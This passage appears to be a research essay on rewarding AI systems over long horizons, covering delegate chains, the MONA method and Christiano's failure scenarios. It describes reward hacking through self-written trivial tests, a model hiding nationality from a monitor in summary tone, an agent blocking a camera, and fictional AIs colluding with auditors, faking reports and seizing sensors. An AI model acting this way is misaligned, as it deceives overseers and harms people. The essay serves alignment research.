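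If she gives in to that temptation, the future self's opinion becomes the training target. Suppose she would give this future a 1 by her own judgement and her future self would give it a 9, while both would give an alternative 7. If she puts a weight $w$ on her future self's opinion, the strange future gets

$$1\times(1-w)+9w=1+8w$$

which exceeds 7 once $w$ is above 0.75. Some deference is therefore harmless here, but near-complete deference brings back the reward for manipulation. With a smaller difference between the two futures, less deference would be enough.

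The same thing can happen even if the rater does not consciously defer. If the forecast consists mostly of reports people will write later, such as reviews and diary entries, those people's opinions determine what the rater sees. In the extreme case, the predictor forecasts only the score that the client will give in four years, and the rater has nothing to add. The procedure then gives the same answers as one trained on predicted hindsight ratings, even though all its human raters judged in advance.

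Developers can reduce this risk by forecasting plain facts, such as where the client lives, what she eats, how much money she has and whether she still sees her old friends. Faking these would take blatant tampering, which a predictor that can report tampering would catch. But such facts don't show whether an unfamiliar life is a good one. A client can easily tell from them whether she will be healthy and solvent next month, but it is much harder to tell whether new beliefs she will hold in ten years are wisdom or indoctrination.

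Asking people from other possible futures doesn't remove the difficulty, because the future in question may look just as strange to them. The client may do better to decide in advance which influences on her views she will accept, such as certain books, friends and teachers, than to try to detect every harmful one. She could then use the adviser's forecasts to avoid the rest. This would be awkward in practice, because much of what changes people's minds comes from other people, who may be using AI advisers of their own.

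### A chain of delegates

Christiano and colleagues propose evaluating a distant future through a chain of judgements, each covering a short period, so that no one today has to understand that future. First, a person compares possible versions of herself 24 hours from now, looking at what would happen to each, and picks the one she would most like to put in charge of later decisions. For example, she will probably pick a version who has eaten over one who has missed a meal. She can also pick someone else, such as a person she considers wiser.

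Her choice is $H_1$. The AI system predicts whom $H_1$ would choose, calls that person $H_2$, and continues this way for a long time. It then takes the action it predicts the last delegate would like best. Nobody has to wait, because the system predicts every choice after the first.

With yearly links, someone in 2028 would judge whether 2029 was going well. If it was, someone in 2029 would judge 2030. No one today or in 2028 would have to decide whether the people of 2030 had good reasons for their opinions. This differs from simply asking the people of 2030 because someone would have checked each step leading to them.

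The obvious worry is that small mistakes accumulate. As an illustration, suppose that every link has an independent 1% chance of passing control to someone whose judgement has gone wrong, and that nobody later corrects the mistake. After 30 yearly links, the chance that the chain is still sound is

$$0.99^{30}\approx0.74$$

Daily links are easier to judge because a person changes less in a day, but there are about 11,000 of them in 30 years. To reach the same 74%, each daily choice could go wrong only about once in 36,000 times. Shorter steps therefore help only if each one is far less likely to go wrong.

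Christiano and colleagues accept this risk as essentially unavoidable. People already make daily choices that affect who they will become, and any hope that they will reach good conclusions in old age depends on a similar chain of choices. The system gives them forecasts and acts on their choices, but they can remain as cautious about changing themselves as before. They also don't have to become wiser as fast as AI becomes more capable, provided it keeps them safe in the meantime.

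The comparison with ordinary life is fair for everyday mistakes but weaker for mistakes that the search itself selects. Nobody now chooses among thousands of carefully forecast versions of tomorrow. A system that finds the version someone likes best will tend to find the one she most overrates. Repeating this at each link in the chain could make mistakes more common than in a life without such a system. Christiano and colleagues treat deliberate manipulation as a separate problem that the chain alone doesn't solve.

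Another doubt is whether any system could predict the opinions of a delegate many links away. The proposed answer is that the system needs to predict very little detail. It can predict that future people would rather be alive, safe and in control of resources than not, so it can protect them, acquire resources on their behalf and let them decide later how to use them. Similarly, the adviser's client needn't know today what she will want at seventy, because savings will be useful in most cases. The answer works less well when keeping options open means giving up something valuable now. The adviser still has to decide whether the client should spend money on her children's education now or keep it for a retirement whose aims neither of them knows.

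The proposal is a rough sketch without experiments. It makes the simplifying assumption that each action has one definite result. When results are uncertain, the person at each link has to choose between options that make different delegates more or less likely, and the proposal needs a rule for combining the delegates' opinions. Christiano and colleagues expect that this can be worked out.

### Rewarding one step at a time

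Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) turned the idea of rewarding approved actions into a training method called MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) and tested it. They wanted to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward through an undesired plan that needs at least two steps to work.

The adviser could learn such a plan. Suppose its first step is to choose whether the client receives full statements or one-line summaries, and its second is to put her money into an honest fund or a fraudulent one. The table gives illustrative ratings.

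| First step | Rating | Second step | Rating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full statements | 1 | Honest fund | 5 | 6 |
| Full statements | 1 | Fraudulent fund | 0 | 1 |
| Summaries | 0 | Honest fund | 5 | 5 |
| Summaries | 0 | Fraudulent fund | 8 | 8 |

The fraud gets a good rating only if the client no longer sees full statements. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the total, so it teaches the adviser to switch her to summaries and then buy the fraudulent fund. In each state $s$, it favours the action $a$ with the highest value of

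$$r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$$

where $V$ is the value function and $s'$ is the next state. MONA removes the value term. It favours the action with the highest value of

$$r^{I}(s,a)+r^{A}(s,a)$$

where $r^{I}$ is the immediate reward and $r^{A}$ is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. If the ratings in the table combine immediate reward and approval, the MONA adviser chooses full statements, because 1 is more than 0. It then chooses the honest fund, because 5 is more than 0.

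The change to the training code is small. Developers let the system act as usual, cut each recorded episode into separate one-step episodes, add the overseer's approval to each step's reward, and apply their normal algorithm. The system can still follow long plans, but it learns only those whose individual steps the overseer considers worthwhile.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that when a MONA agent chooses an action, its objective gives it no incentive to control any later state or reward. It still has an incentive to influence the approval of the current step, for example by persuading the overseer that the step will turn out well. MONA therefore doesn't prevent single-step reward hacking such as flattery. If the client in the example had asked for summaries herself, the MONA adviser would choose the fraudulent fund, since 8 is more than 5.

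The MONA paper also proves that short-sighted training can produce a good policy. If the approval for each action equals the future reward that the best possible policy would earn after it, MONA finds a policy that is just as good. If the approval equals the future reward that a human expert would earn by taking over after the action, the MONA policy earns at least as much as the expert. In both cases someone has to supply these future rewards, which is most of the original difficulty for a four-year plan.

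### Tests, loans and a blocked camera

The experiments compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In one, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash received a programming problem, wrote ten tests for it and then wrote code to solve it. Another model scored whether the tests were correct, but not how much of the problem they covered. The code's score depended on how many of Gemini's tests it passed, with a small penalty for length. Farquhar and colleagues told Gemini to act as a bad programmer, because it was already too good at such problems to improve much.

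After about 500 training steps, the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning had found the loophole. When asked for a function that sorts a list, it wrote the same test ten times, with a list that was already sorted, and then wrote code that returned its input unchanged. Leaving out the sorting made the code eight characters shorter, which reduced the length penalty by 0.016. The MONA model sorted the list. It received less reward in training but did better on separate tests that checked whether the code solved the problem. The two models were scored the same way and differed only in whether the reward for the code also influenced how the model learned to write tests.

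In the loan setting, the same model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. It was not supposed to use the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. Farquhar and colleagues constructed the data so that the correct answer was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones. The correct answer matched the applicant's finances only 70% of the time. With 1 point for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, the best average score without using nationality was $0.7-0.3=0.4$.

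The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning exceeded that limit while receiving almost no penalties from the monitor. It had learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. A Welsh teacher who earned \$61,468 and spent \$61,113 got a fairly favourable summary, while the summary for an otherwise identical English teacher dwelt on how little money she had left. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, this model's performance fell sharply. The MONA model's performance did not, and its score stayed at about the best level possible without nationality.

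The result is good evidence that ordinary reinforcement learning can teach a model to pass itself hidden information, but weaker evidence that the monitor caused the hiding. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the model still encoded nationality covertly. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training.

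The remaining setting, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it sees a box fall in. The agent can get both boxes into the hole by pushing one in front of the camera to block its view. Each box earns 1 point and each step subtracts 0.01, so a second box offsets the penalty for 100 steps, twice the length of the longest episode. An agent that plans far enough ahead will therefore always prefer to block the camera.

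With accurate approval and a horizon of one step, the agent pushed in a single box as intended. Longer horizons made it more likely to block the camera. When Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well, but even with large errors, at some horizons it did the task without blocking the camera. In another test, an agent that initially blocked the camera every time stopped doing so after MONA training.

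The researchers built all these settings to contain a multi-step hack, and the two with language models lasted only two steps. In every setting, the approval came from another model's scores or a known good policy, not from people. Another setting, in which two models bid against each other in a series of auctions, was inconclusive because ordinary reinforcement learning didn't produce the collusion the researchers expected. The results show that the mechanism works where someone can judge a step fairly well on its own, but they leave open whether people can do this for the 48 monthly decisions of a four-year investment plan.

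### What one-step training gives up

In 2016, the Go-playing program AlphaGo made a move against Lee Sedol that baffled top players, who later recognised it as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that MONA could have produced it, because no human overseer would have approved of it beforehand. MONA shares this limit with approval-directed agents. To avoid bad strategies that people don't understand, it gives up some good ones too.

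That trade-off makes little sense for a game, where the reward can't be misleading. It makes more sense for the adviser, whose measured results may be false and whose worst mistakes could cost people their savings. For today's systems, Farquhar and colleagues recommend better monitoring instead of MONA, except where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable and the developers don't trust their monitor to catch them all.

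Developers can also choose a horizon between one step and the whole episode. A longer horizon usually produces a more capable system with more opportunities for reward hacking, though not always. In a small example from the paper, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91, while one that looks two steps ahead earns −91. The size of a step also matters. If choosing an entire four-year portfolio counts as a single step, MONA can't prevent problems within that step.

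### Where the approval comes from

MONA protects less against reward hacking the more its approval depends on actual results. Farquhar and colleagues showed this in the loan setting by replacing the approval of each summary with an actual outcome. They gave the summary to a frozen copy of the model, which training could not change, and used the reward for the copy's decision as the approval. Hacking quickly returned, as the model learned to write summaries whose tone led the frozen copy to reject English applicants.

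The experiment, which was related to an earlier method called decoupled approval, shows that separating the judge from the model being trained gives little protection. Training couldn't alter the frozen copy that acted as judge, but the model being trained wrote everything the copy read. An overseer who reads the summary and asks whether it is sensible has no reason to prefer the biased version. Farquhar and colleagues therefore want approval to depend on whether the plan seems good to the overseer rather than on its consequences in the world.

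They describe a range of ways to produce approval. The most cautious is for the overseer to approve a step only if it would help her finish the task herself. A slightly more permissive option, which they expect will often be the right choice, is for her to estimate how useful the step will be if the system carries on. The least cautious is to let the system finish the task in the real world and reward the step according to the result, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

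Better forecasts fall between these extremes and can cause trouble because they are accurate. Suppose the overseer consults a prediction market before approving each loan summary. Traders might notice the hidden nationality and predict a high reward without ever mentioning that the method is unacceptable. The overseer would then approve the hack without understanding it. The same could happen to the adviser's client if she approved each step based on the balance it was predicted to produce. A forecast helps her only if it also shows what she would object to, such as the fund paying old investors with new investors' money.

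Farquhar and colleagues also compare MONA with the simulated hindsight that Liang and colleagues used to train shopping chatbots. They argue that for future superhuman systems it will be safer to judge in foresight and deal with flattery and other single-step problems separately. That may be right for systems that can carry out long plans nobody understands. But for a chatbot that misdescribes a television, the evidence for hindsight is stronger, because it improved what 200 real people bought, while MONA does not fix the problem.

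Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tried several ways of constructing the approval. He also checked the original team's released data, without a new training run, and confirmed that ordinary reinforcement learning blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5% of episodes and behaved as intended in 7.7%. MONA with accurate approval never hacked and behaved as intended in 99.9%.

Heath then replaced the accurate approval with a learned one. He trained one simple classifier to predict whether a step would lead to the intended behaviour and another to predict whether it would lead to hacking, and used the difference between their outputs as the reward. In the best run with this approval, the agent never hacked, but it did what was intended in only 11.9% of episodes and failed at the task in the rest.

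The absence of hacking means little, because an agent that can barely push a box is unlikely to block a camera with one. The best run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most configurations had only one run. With more training, the agent might have learned the task, the hack or both. Heath's second classifier also needs examples in which someone has already identified hacking, whereas MONA was meant to work without anyone detecting it. His pilot shows that developers can test different kinds of approval in the same experiment, but it doesn't yet show which kinds preserve both safety and performance.

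### The targets compared

The table compares these methods with the earlier ones. The last column lists what a system could change to do better on the target without improving the real outcome.

| Training target | What people see | When they judge | What the system can influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured quantity | No individual results; they choose the measure | Before training | The records, and anything the measure omits |
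| Early indicator | Past links between early and late results | Before training | The indicator, without the late result it used to predict |
| Ordinary RLHF rating | The answer | Right after the answer | The rater's expectations |
| Hindsight rating of real results | The part of the outcome that reaches them | After the consequences | The visible evidence, and the rater's beliefs and standards |
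| Hindsight rating of simulated results | A simulated outcome | After the simulation, before most real consequences | Which of the simulator's errors come into play, and the rater's attitude to the result |
| Rating of a forecast | The predicted results of each plan | Before the plan begins | Which of the predictor's errors come into play, and the records it forecasts |
| Chain of delegates | Predicted changes over one short period | Before the action, with later judgements predicted | Small changes that each delegate fails to notice |
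| Approval of an action | The proposed action and its context | Before the action, usually in a prediction | How good the action looks to the overseer |
| MONA | One step and its immediate result | Before the step's later consequences | How good that step looks to the overseer |

Developers can combine approaches from different rows. They could train the adviser with MONA on monthly approvals while keeping records of how clients fare over four years. If those records showed that overseers consistently approve of funds that later collapse, the overseers could learn to look for the warning signs. But if the developers automatically retrained the approval model on the adviser's own results, any trick that had produced good-looking balances would start to earn approval. Outcomes would again shape the reward, only more slowly. To avoid this, a person would have to understand why a past step had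 worked before approving similar ones.

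## Whether better measures can keep up over long horizons

An overseer who must understand every step before approving it will slow an AI adviser down. Judging by results avoids that delay, and when a good result turns out to be fake, developers can improve the measure and train again. Paul Christiano has argued, in an essay and later in a short story, that people may not be able to keep this up, even if they handle each problem competently.

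### Goals that are easy to measure

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) contrasts persuading Bob to vote for Alice with helping him decide whether electing her would bring about the society he wants. A system can persuade Bob by trying many approaches and keeping whichever ones work. It can't rely on trial and error to help him decide, because no quick result shows whether its help was any good. Similarly, it is easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime, and easier to increase someone's wealth on paper than her real control over resources.

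Companies and governments already find measurable goals easier to pursue than ones that are hard to measure. Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap, because a system can search a huge range of strategies for those that improve a measurement. A police force might lower its complaint figures by hiding its failures and intimidating people who complain. For a while, people would recognise such problems, improve the proxies and ban the worst abuses. But as the world grew more complicated, they would need AI systems to help with this too, and would have to train those systems on something measurable, perhaps over a longer period.

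Christiano doubts there would be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. People really would get richer for a while, and a country that slowed down would fall behind its rivals. The AI systems would also be pursuing the appearance of prosperity as one of their easily measured goals.

### A world with no reports of trouble

In *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, the adviser's Ponzi scheme is one of several early accidents. AI systems design factories, choose investments and plan wars. People can no longer judge the designs or the plans, so they judge the results, such as whether a factory's products sell. In another accident, a factory colludes with its auditors and publishes an excellent quarterly report despite having no revenue. In a war game, the defending drones let the enemy take a city as long as messages from the city still indicate that all is well.

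People respond sensibly, giving an AI adviser a large penalty whenever someone discovers a fraud, however late. Enough past frauds exist for the adviser to learn to avoid plans that people will eventually recognise as fraudulent. When someone corrects an audit, the new figures replace the old ones and the factory gets a penalty. People use satellites to check on the city, audit the auditors, film the auditors' offices in case someone threatens them, and surround each camera with a hundred others. The AI systems learn to treat early indicators only as clues to the real target, which includes having nothing look suspicious next year.

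All of this works for a long time. When untraceable drones start to steal and kidnap, new rules and surveillance make someone liable for each attack, and cities become safe again. Hardly anyone understands the rules, but people can tell they are safe, and by every available measure they are also healthier and happier.

By then, every machine avoids actions that would lead to a report of trouble. While people still understood the world, serious harm would probably have been reported. Later they can't tell whether a factory makes widgets or weapons without asking another AI system. Some AI auditors always find nothing wrong, while more suspicious ones always find a problem that they can't demonstrate. The machines avoid any catastrophe that would show up on camera, because their forecasts would include it first. Eventually they cause one that leaves no trace in the reports. They seize the sensors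 and data centres, replace the training data with good news, and stop or kill anyone who would interfere.

Christiano has explained that every machine in the story is individually misaligned, so the disaster doesn't come from well-meaning machines getting in each other's way. Each machine looks for a plan whose outcome people will judge good in hindsight, and succeeds.

In the story, alignment is harder than he expects, society copes better and the outcome is worse. He placed it at roughly the 10th to 20th percentile of his expectations on each count and didn't offer it as a forecast. The story also assumes that the machines keep pursuing what people will approve of, which he considers one of its least realistic features because systems might learn some unrelated goal instead.

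The argument behind the story rests on three claims: training favours whatever people eventually record as good, people can extend their measures only by thinking of problems the existing ones would miss, and this work falls behind as the world becomes harder to understand.

### Moving the cut-off

A penalty for fraud "whenever someone discovers it" still has a deadline in practice, because developers have to stop waiting at some point and give each past decision a score, known as a label, to train on. If the adviser's developers do this at the end of year four, they catch plan A but miss a fund that reports 8% a year for four years and loses 60% in the fifth.

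| Judged at the end of | Plan B | Fund that collapses in year five | Fund that collapses in year six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year four | 117.0 | 136.0 | 136.0 |
| Year five | 121.7 | 54.4 | 146.9 |
| Year six | 126.5 | – | 58.8 |

Waiting until year five catches the first of these funds but gives the other an even bigger lead over plan B. The extra year still helps. Suppose every fraudulent fund has a 30% chance of collapsing each year. Of 1,000 such funds, about 240 last beyond year four, 168 beyond year five and only 28 beyond year ten. Waiting longer therefore makes fraud a much worse bet for an adviser that can't tell which funds will last, but if the adviser can tell, training steers it toward those 28.

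Each extension also delays every label by a year. Advice given in 2026 gets its label in 2030 under a four-year rule and in 2031 under a five-year one. By then the developers may have replaced the adviser several times, and the label shows how an old system's choice turned out in a market that may have changed.

A simple model shows how the two effects compare. Suppose frauds collapse at the same 30% rate, and a fixed share of the remaining lessons becomes outdated with each year of waiting. If that share is 15%, the proportion of frauds that a wait of $T$ years exposes while the lesson still applies is

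$$(1-0.7^{T})\times0.85^{T}$$

| Years of waiting | Frauds exposed | Exposed and still relevant, 15% outdated a year | Exposed and still relevant, 30% outdated a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 26% | 21% |
| 2 | 51% | 37% | 25% |
| 3 | 66% | 40% | 23% |
| 4 | 76% | 40% | 18% |
| 5 | 83% | 37% | 14% |
| 10 | 97% | 19% | 3% |

The best wait is three or four years with slow change and two years with faster change. The percentages are invented, but in this model faster change shortens the best wait no matter how quickly frauds collapse. In Christiano's story the world keeps speeding up, so labels go out of date faster, although frauds may take just as long to collapse.

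Measuring outcomes only up to a cut-off date can also mislead when nobody is cheating. *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (Clarke, 2020) gives the example of a health system that tries to minimise excess deaths over a short period during a pandemic. It might recommend a complete lockdown, whose effects on mental health and the economy could cause more deaths later.

A surrogate index or an archive of past decisions would shorten the wait for feedback, but old records become less useful as the world changes faster. The chain of delegates would avoid a single final date for judgement.

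### Harm that never enters the data

Waiting longer to collect ratings helps only if someone eventually reports the harm. Suppose 100 clients follow a risky plan. Ninety-five do well and rate it 8, while five lose everything and never answer the survey. If we count those five as 0, the plan's true average is 7.6, but its recorded average is 8. A safer plan that gets 7.8 from all 100 clients would be better, yet training on the ratings would favour the risky one. Collecting the ratings ten years later wouldn't change this if the five clients still didn't answer.

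The developers could count every missing answer as 0, which would give the risky plan its correct average of 7.6. But that would also lower the scores of plans whose clients were happy but too busy to answer. It would be better to track down a random sample of the people who didn't answer. This can work for clients who have moved house, but not for those who have died or who don't know that the adviser harmed them.

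A survey of the adviser's own clients would also miss the other investors harmed by Plan A, whose savings were the source of its early gains. No survey today can reach people who aren't born yet. Developers can ask someone to speak for them, but the answer would be a judgement about their interests rather than a report of what happened to them.

Some harm also becomes irreversible before anyone thinks to look for it. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* gives the example of someone who uses a language model to design a fusion power generator. It works exactly as advertised, and he shares the plans online. He never asked whether anyone could easily turn the design into a bomb. The model would have said yes, but nothing prompted it to mention the danger. Until somebody builds a bomb, users would be right to rate the generator highly on everything they have measured, and by the time they lower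 their ratings, the plans can't be taken back.

A penalty teaches a system only if there is another round of training. A client's 60% loss can improve the advice later clients get. But if a catastrophe kills or disables the people who would record it, no one can label it for training. Forecasts offer some protection, since people can reject a predicted disaster without living through it. This is why the machines in Christiano's story avoid visible catastrophes. Forecasts can't protect people from a disaster that would leave the predicted records looking normal, or from one that nobody thought to include in the forecast, as with the fusion design.

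### What a penalty teaches

Christiano claims that training favours whatever people eventually record, but this leaves open what the system will learn. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano (2023) discussed a system that breaks a server and gets a low reward when someone notices. Training could teach the system to avoid such behaviour or to make sure that nobody ever flags it. Both policies avoid the penalty, and he thought it very unclear which one training would produce.

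Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who debated the 2019 essay with Christiano, was more optimistic. He expected developers to have too little data on year-long tasks to train on them extensively, so they would train systems on tasks with quick feedback and rely on the skills carrying over. He doubted that a system would learn the narrow goal of reducing reported crime on short tasks and carry it into long ones, because reducing reports over ten minutes has very little in common with reducing them over a year. He thought a general motivation to follow instructions was more likely to carry over, because early in training a system works with human instructions all the time, may have no concept of reward, and isn't yet good at fooling anyone.

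Ngo also distinguished the feedback used in training from the feedback people use to judge a finished system. Training feedback has to be cheap, whereas thousands of researchers might spend years studying the effects of a powerful system already in use. A system not trained on their findings would have had no practice at gaming them. Developers could still select the systems that looked best after a year, but Ngo considered this selection pressure very weak because it is so slow.

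Christiano agreed that transfer from short tasks was the key point and that his essay had glossed over it. He thought developers might have more long-term data than Ngo expected, since 10,000 historical examples of one-year plans seemed realistic to him. He saw a close to 50% chance that results over useful horizons would be too expensive to use for training.

His more important reply was that a system could learn to do whatever its instructor would rate highly. On short tasks this looks almost the same as following instructions, and it earns more reward whenever the instructor makes a mistake. The system could then carry this goal over to long tasks along with its skill. For example, a system that plans well over 100 days could handle 10,000 by gathering money and influence today, then planning for the remaining 9,999 days tomorrow. It could also apply a short-range predictor repeatedly.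 Either method would let the system work over longer periods without improving its goal.

To show how hard long-term failures would be to detect, Christiano imagined a case where what matters is people's evaluations after 100 years, but developers train on evaluations after one week and test on evaluations after one year. He considered this much easier than the real situation, but still saw a significant chance that a system would do well at one year and fail later. If two different goals both lead to behaviour that looks good for as long as anyone can test, developers can't use the test to choose between training methods.

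Ngo's argument gives a reason to doubt that a system would learn the exact metric used in training. It gives less reason to rule out the broader goal of pleasing the evaluator, which, like following instructions, applies to every task. After Christiano explained this, Ngo called that kind of generalisation more plausible, but still thought following instructions came more naturally.

This disagreement is empirical, and neither of them cited an experiment that settles it. Christiano said it was "pretty wide open" whether systems carry short-term goals into longer tasks. He put the chance of good generalisation, if people really try, between about 25% and 75%.

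The more recent experiments offer only indirect evidence. In Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment, the benefits of hindsight training partly carried over to other subjects, which is mildly encouraging, but the new tasks weren't longer. Safety training had mixed effects in the 2026 follow-up to Williams and colleagues' chatbot study, which suggests that a good disposition may not carry over reliably even between short conversations. Farquhar and colleagues' loan experiment, in which a model hid nationality from a monitor, comes closest to Christiano's server example, though it is unclear whether the penalty taught the model to hide it.

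A more direct test would train separate systems on tasks lasting up to an hour, a day or a week, with evaluators who make a known mistake. Researchers would then give every system month-long tasks in which exploiting that mistake conflicts with the instructions, and check the real results separately. If systems trained on longer tasks exploited the mistake more often, that would support Christiano's concern. If nearly all of them followed the instructions, Ngo's view would look stronger. Christiano said in 2023 that if the problem was real, he expected clear experimental evidence before it became catastrophic. A month-long test could provide some of that evidence, but it couldn't rule out a failure that takes ten years to appear.

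### Noticing a bad measure

In Christiano's story, people can use their existing sensors to build and protect new ones, but the new sensors can only improve on a metric people already have. To extend the sensors' reach, people need a new idea about what could go wrong. Many real measures improve more simply, when somebody sees that one has failed.

A critic who writes as grue_slinky argues that people usually try new methods too widely, find out where they don't work and stop, seldom causing harm on a large scale. The critic's example is the mathematician George Dantzig, who invented an efficient optimisation method in the late 1940s and used it to plan his diet. The first result included 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig removed vinegar from the list, and the next result included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts, he settled on a common-sense diet.

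The same critic saw no sign of Christiano's slow catastrophe by the end of the 2010s, although machine learning was already in wide use. One reply was that the essay describes a world in which AI is responsible for a very large share of the economy, perhaps more than 90%. The 2010s are therefore weak evidence either way, and supporters of the argument can point to little that has already happened.

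Dantzig's case is good evidence that people can correct a measure when its failures are obvious and do little harm. He could see that the diet was absurd before he drank any vinegar. But Plan A's client sees three years of good returns before anything looks wrong, and the user of the fusion design has no reason to suspect a problem.

In the comments on *What failure looks like*, Donald Hobson gave examples of tricks that people would catch quickly. A system meant to reduce traffic jams might send drivers around in circles, because moving cars don't count as part of a jam. One meant to reduce crime might lengthen the forms for reporting it. People would have to patch such a system many times before it found a trick they didn't notice, so Hobson expected the gap between its goal and theirs to stay fairly small. But each patch removes only a trick that someone has noticed, so if training continues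 after every patch, the remaining tricks will tend to be ones people can't see.

Institutions can catch some deliberate deception too. Clarke discusses CompStat, a system that US police departments use to track crime and police activity. The figures influenced promotions and pay, so officers had a reason to record fewer crimes. One year, New York's reported crime was down 80%, while officers said in interviews that the real fall was about 40%. People eventually discovered the manipulation, but only after it had harmed victims of crimes that went unrecorded. Clarke took these figures from a podcast, so they are more useful as an illustration than as a measurement.

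Clarke worries that AI systems will lack the checks and common sense that help human institutions notice such things, and that their manipulation will be harder to detect. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that AI systems are far easier to inspect than human minds. An institution needn't become harder to check if AI systems replace its staff one at a time, though it probably will if a single system replaces the whole institution. Clarke agreed that the essay better fits a world where AI systems replace individual people, but added that competition could push companies toward arrangements of AI systems that nobody can understand.

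### Whether people fall behind

Better AI could also help people improve their measures. Carl Shulman objected to the 2019 essay, arguing that a partly controlled world wouldn't last, so there would be no long decline. He thought people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and to undo harms such as manipulation by social media feeds. If they had already lost the power to do that, they would go on to lose nearly all control.

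Christiano had already granted part of this in the same exchange. He thought people would most likely solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. Even if they failed, he expected them to have AI systems that could defend them against others for a long time. Most ways of corrupting a sensor leave hints at an intermediate stage, and a weaker AI could recognise them and assign a low reward. He expected this defence to break down eventually, but quite late.

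Ngo also argued that today's economic planners can't observe many of the quantities that matter to them, whereas an automated economy would produce far more measurements and better tools for analysing them. He thought people would miss a disaster in such an economy only if large parts of it were almost beyond their understanding. Christiano replied mainly that people could keep working on the problem and still fail to solve it in time, particularly if they began to invest heavily only five or ten years before AI transformed the world.

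Suppose reviewers can examine 100 new kinds of machinery a year and the economy produces 50. Production will reach their limit in one year if it doubles annually, but if it doubles every ten years, they have a decade to train more reviewers and improve their tools. Christiano guessed that going from a slightly strange world to one that AI had completely transformed would take between 3 and 30 years. He centred his 2021 story on a transition of about three years, and said that a much slower one would be significantly less frightening because people would have time to solve the problems. This part of the dispute is also empirical, but much of the evidence will come only during the transition.

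People may understand a problem in time and still fail to fix it. Clarke lists several reasons why people might keep a measure they know to be bad. A company that drops it may lose to competitors, and businesses that profit from it may lobby against new rules. The problem may also be unclear, because the measured quantities will all be improving while critics may have only a vague sense that life could be better. AI systems might also resist changes that would lower their scores. Once AI systems do most medical and legal work, societies may close the schools that train human doctors and lawyers, which would leave few people able to take over or to judge the systems' work independently.
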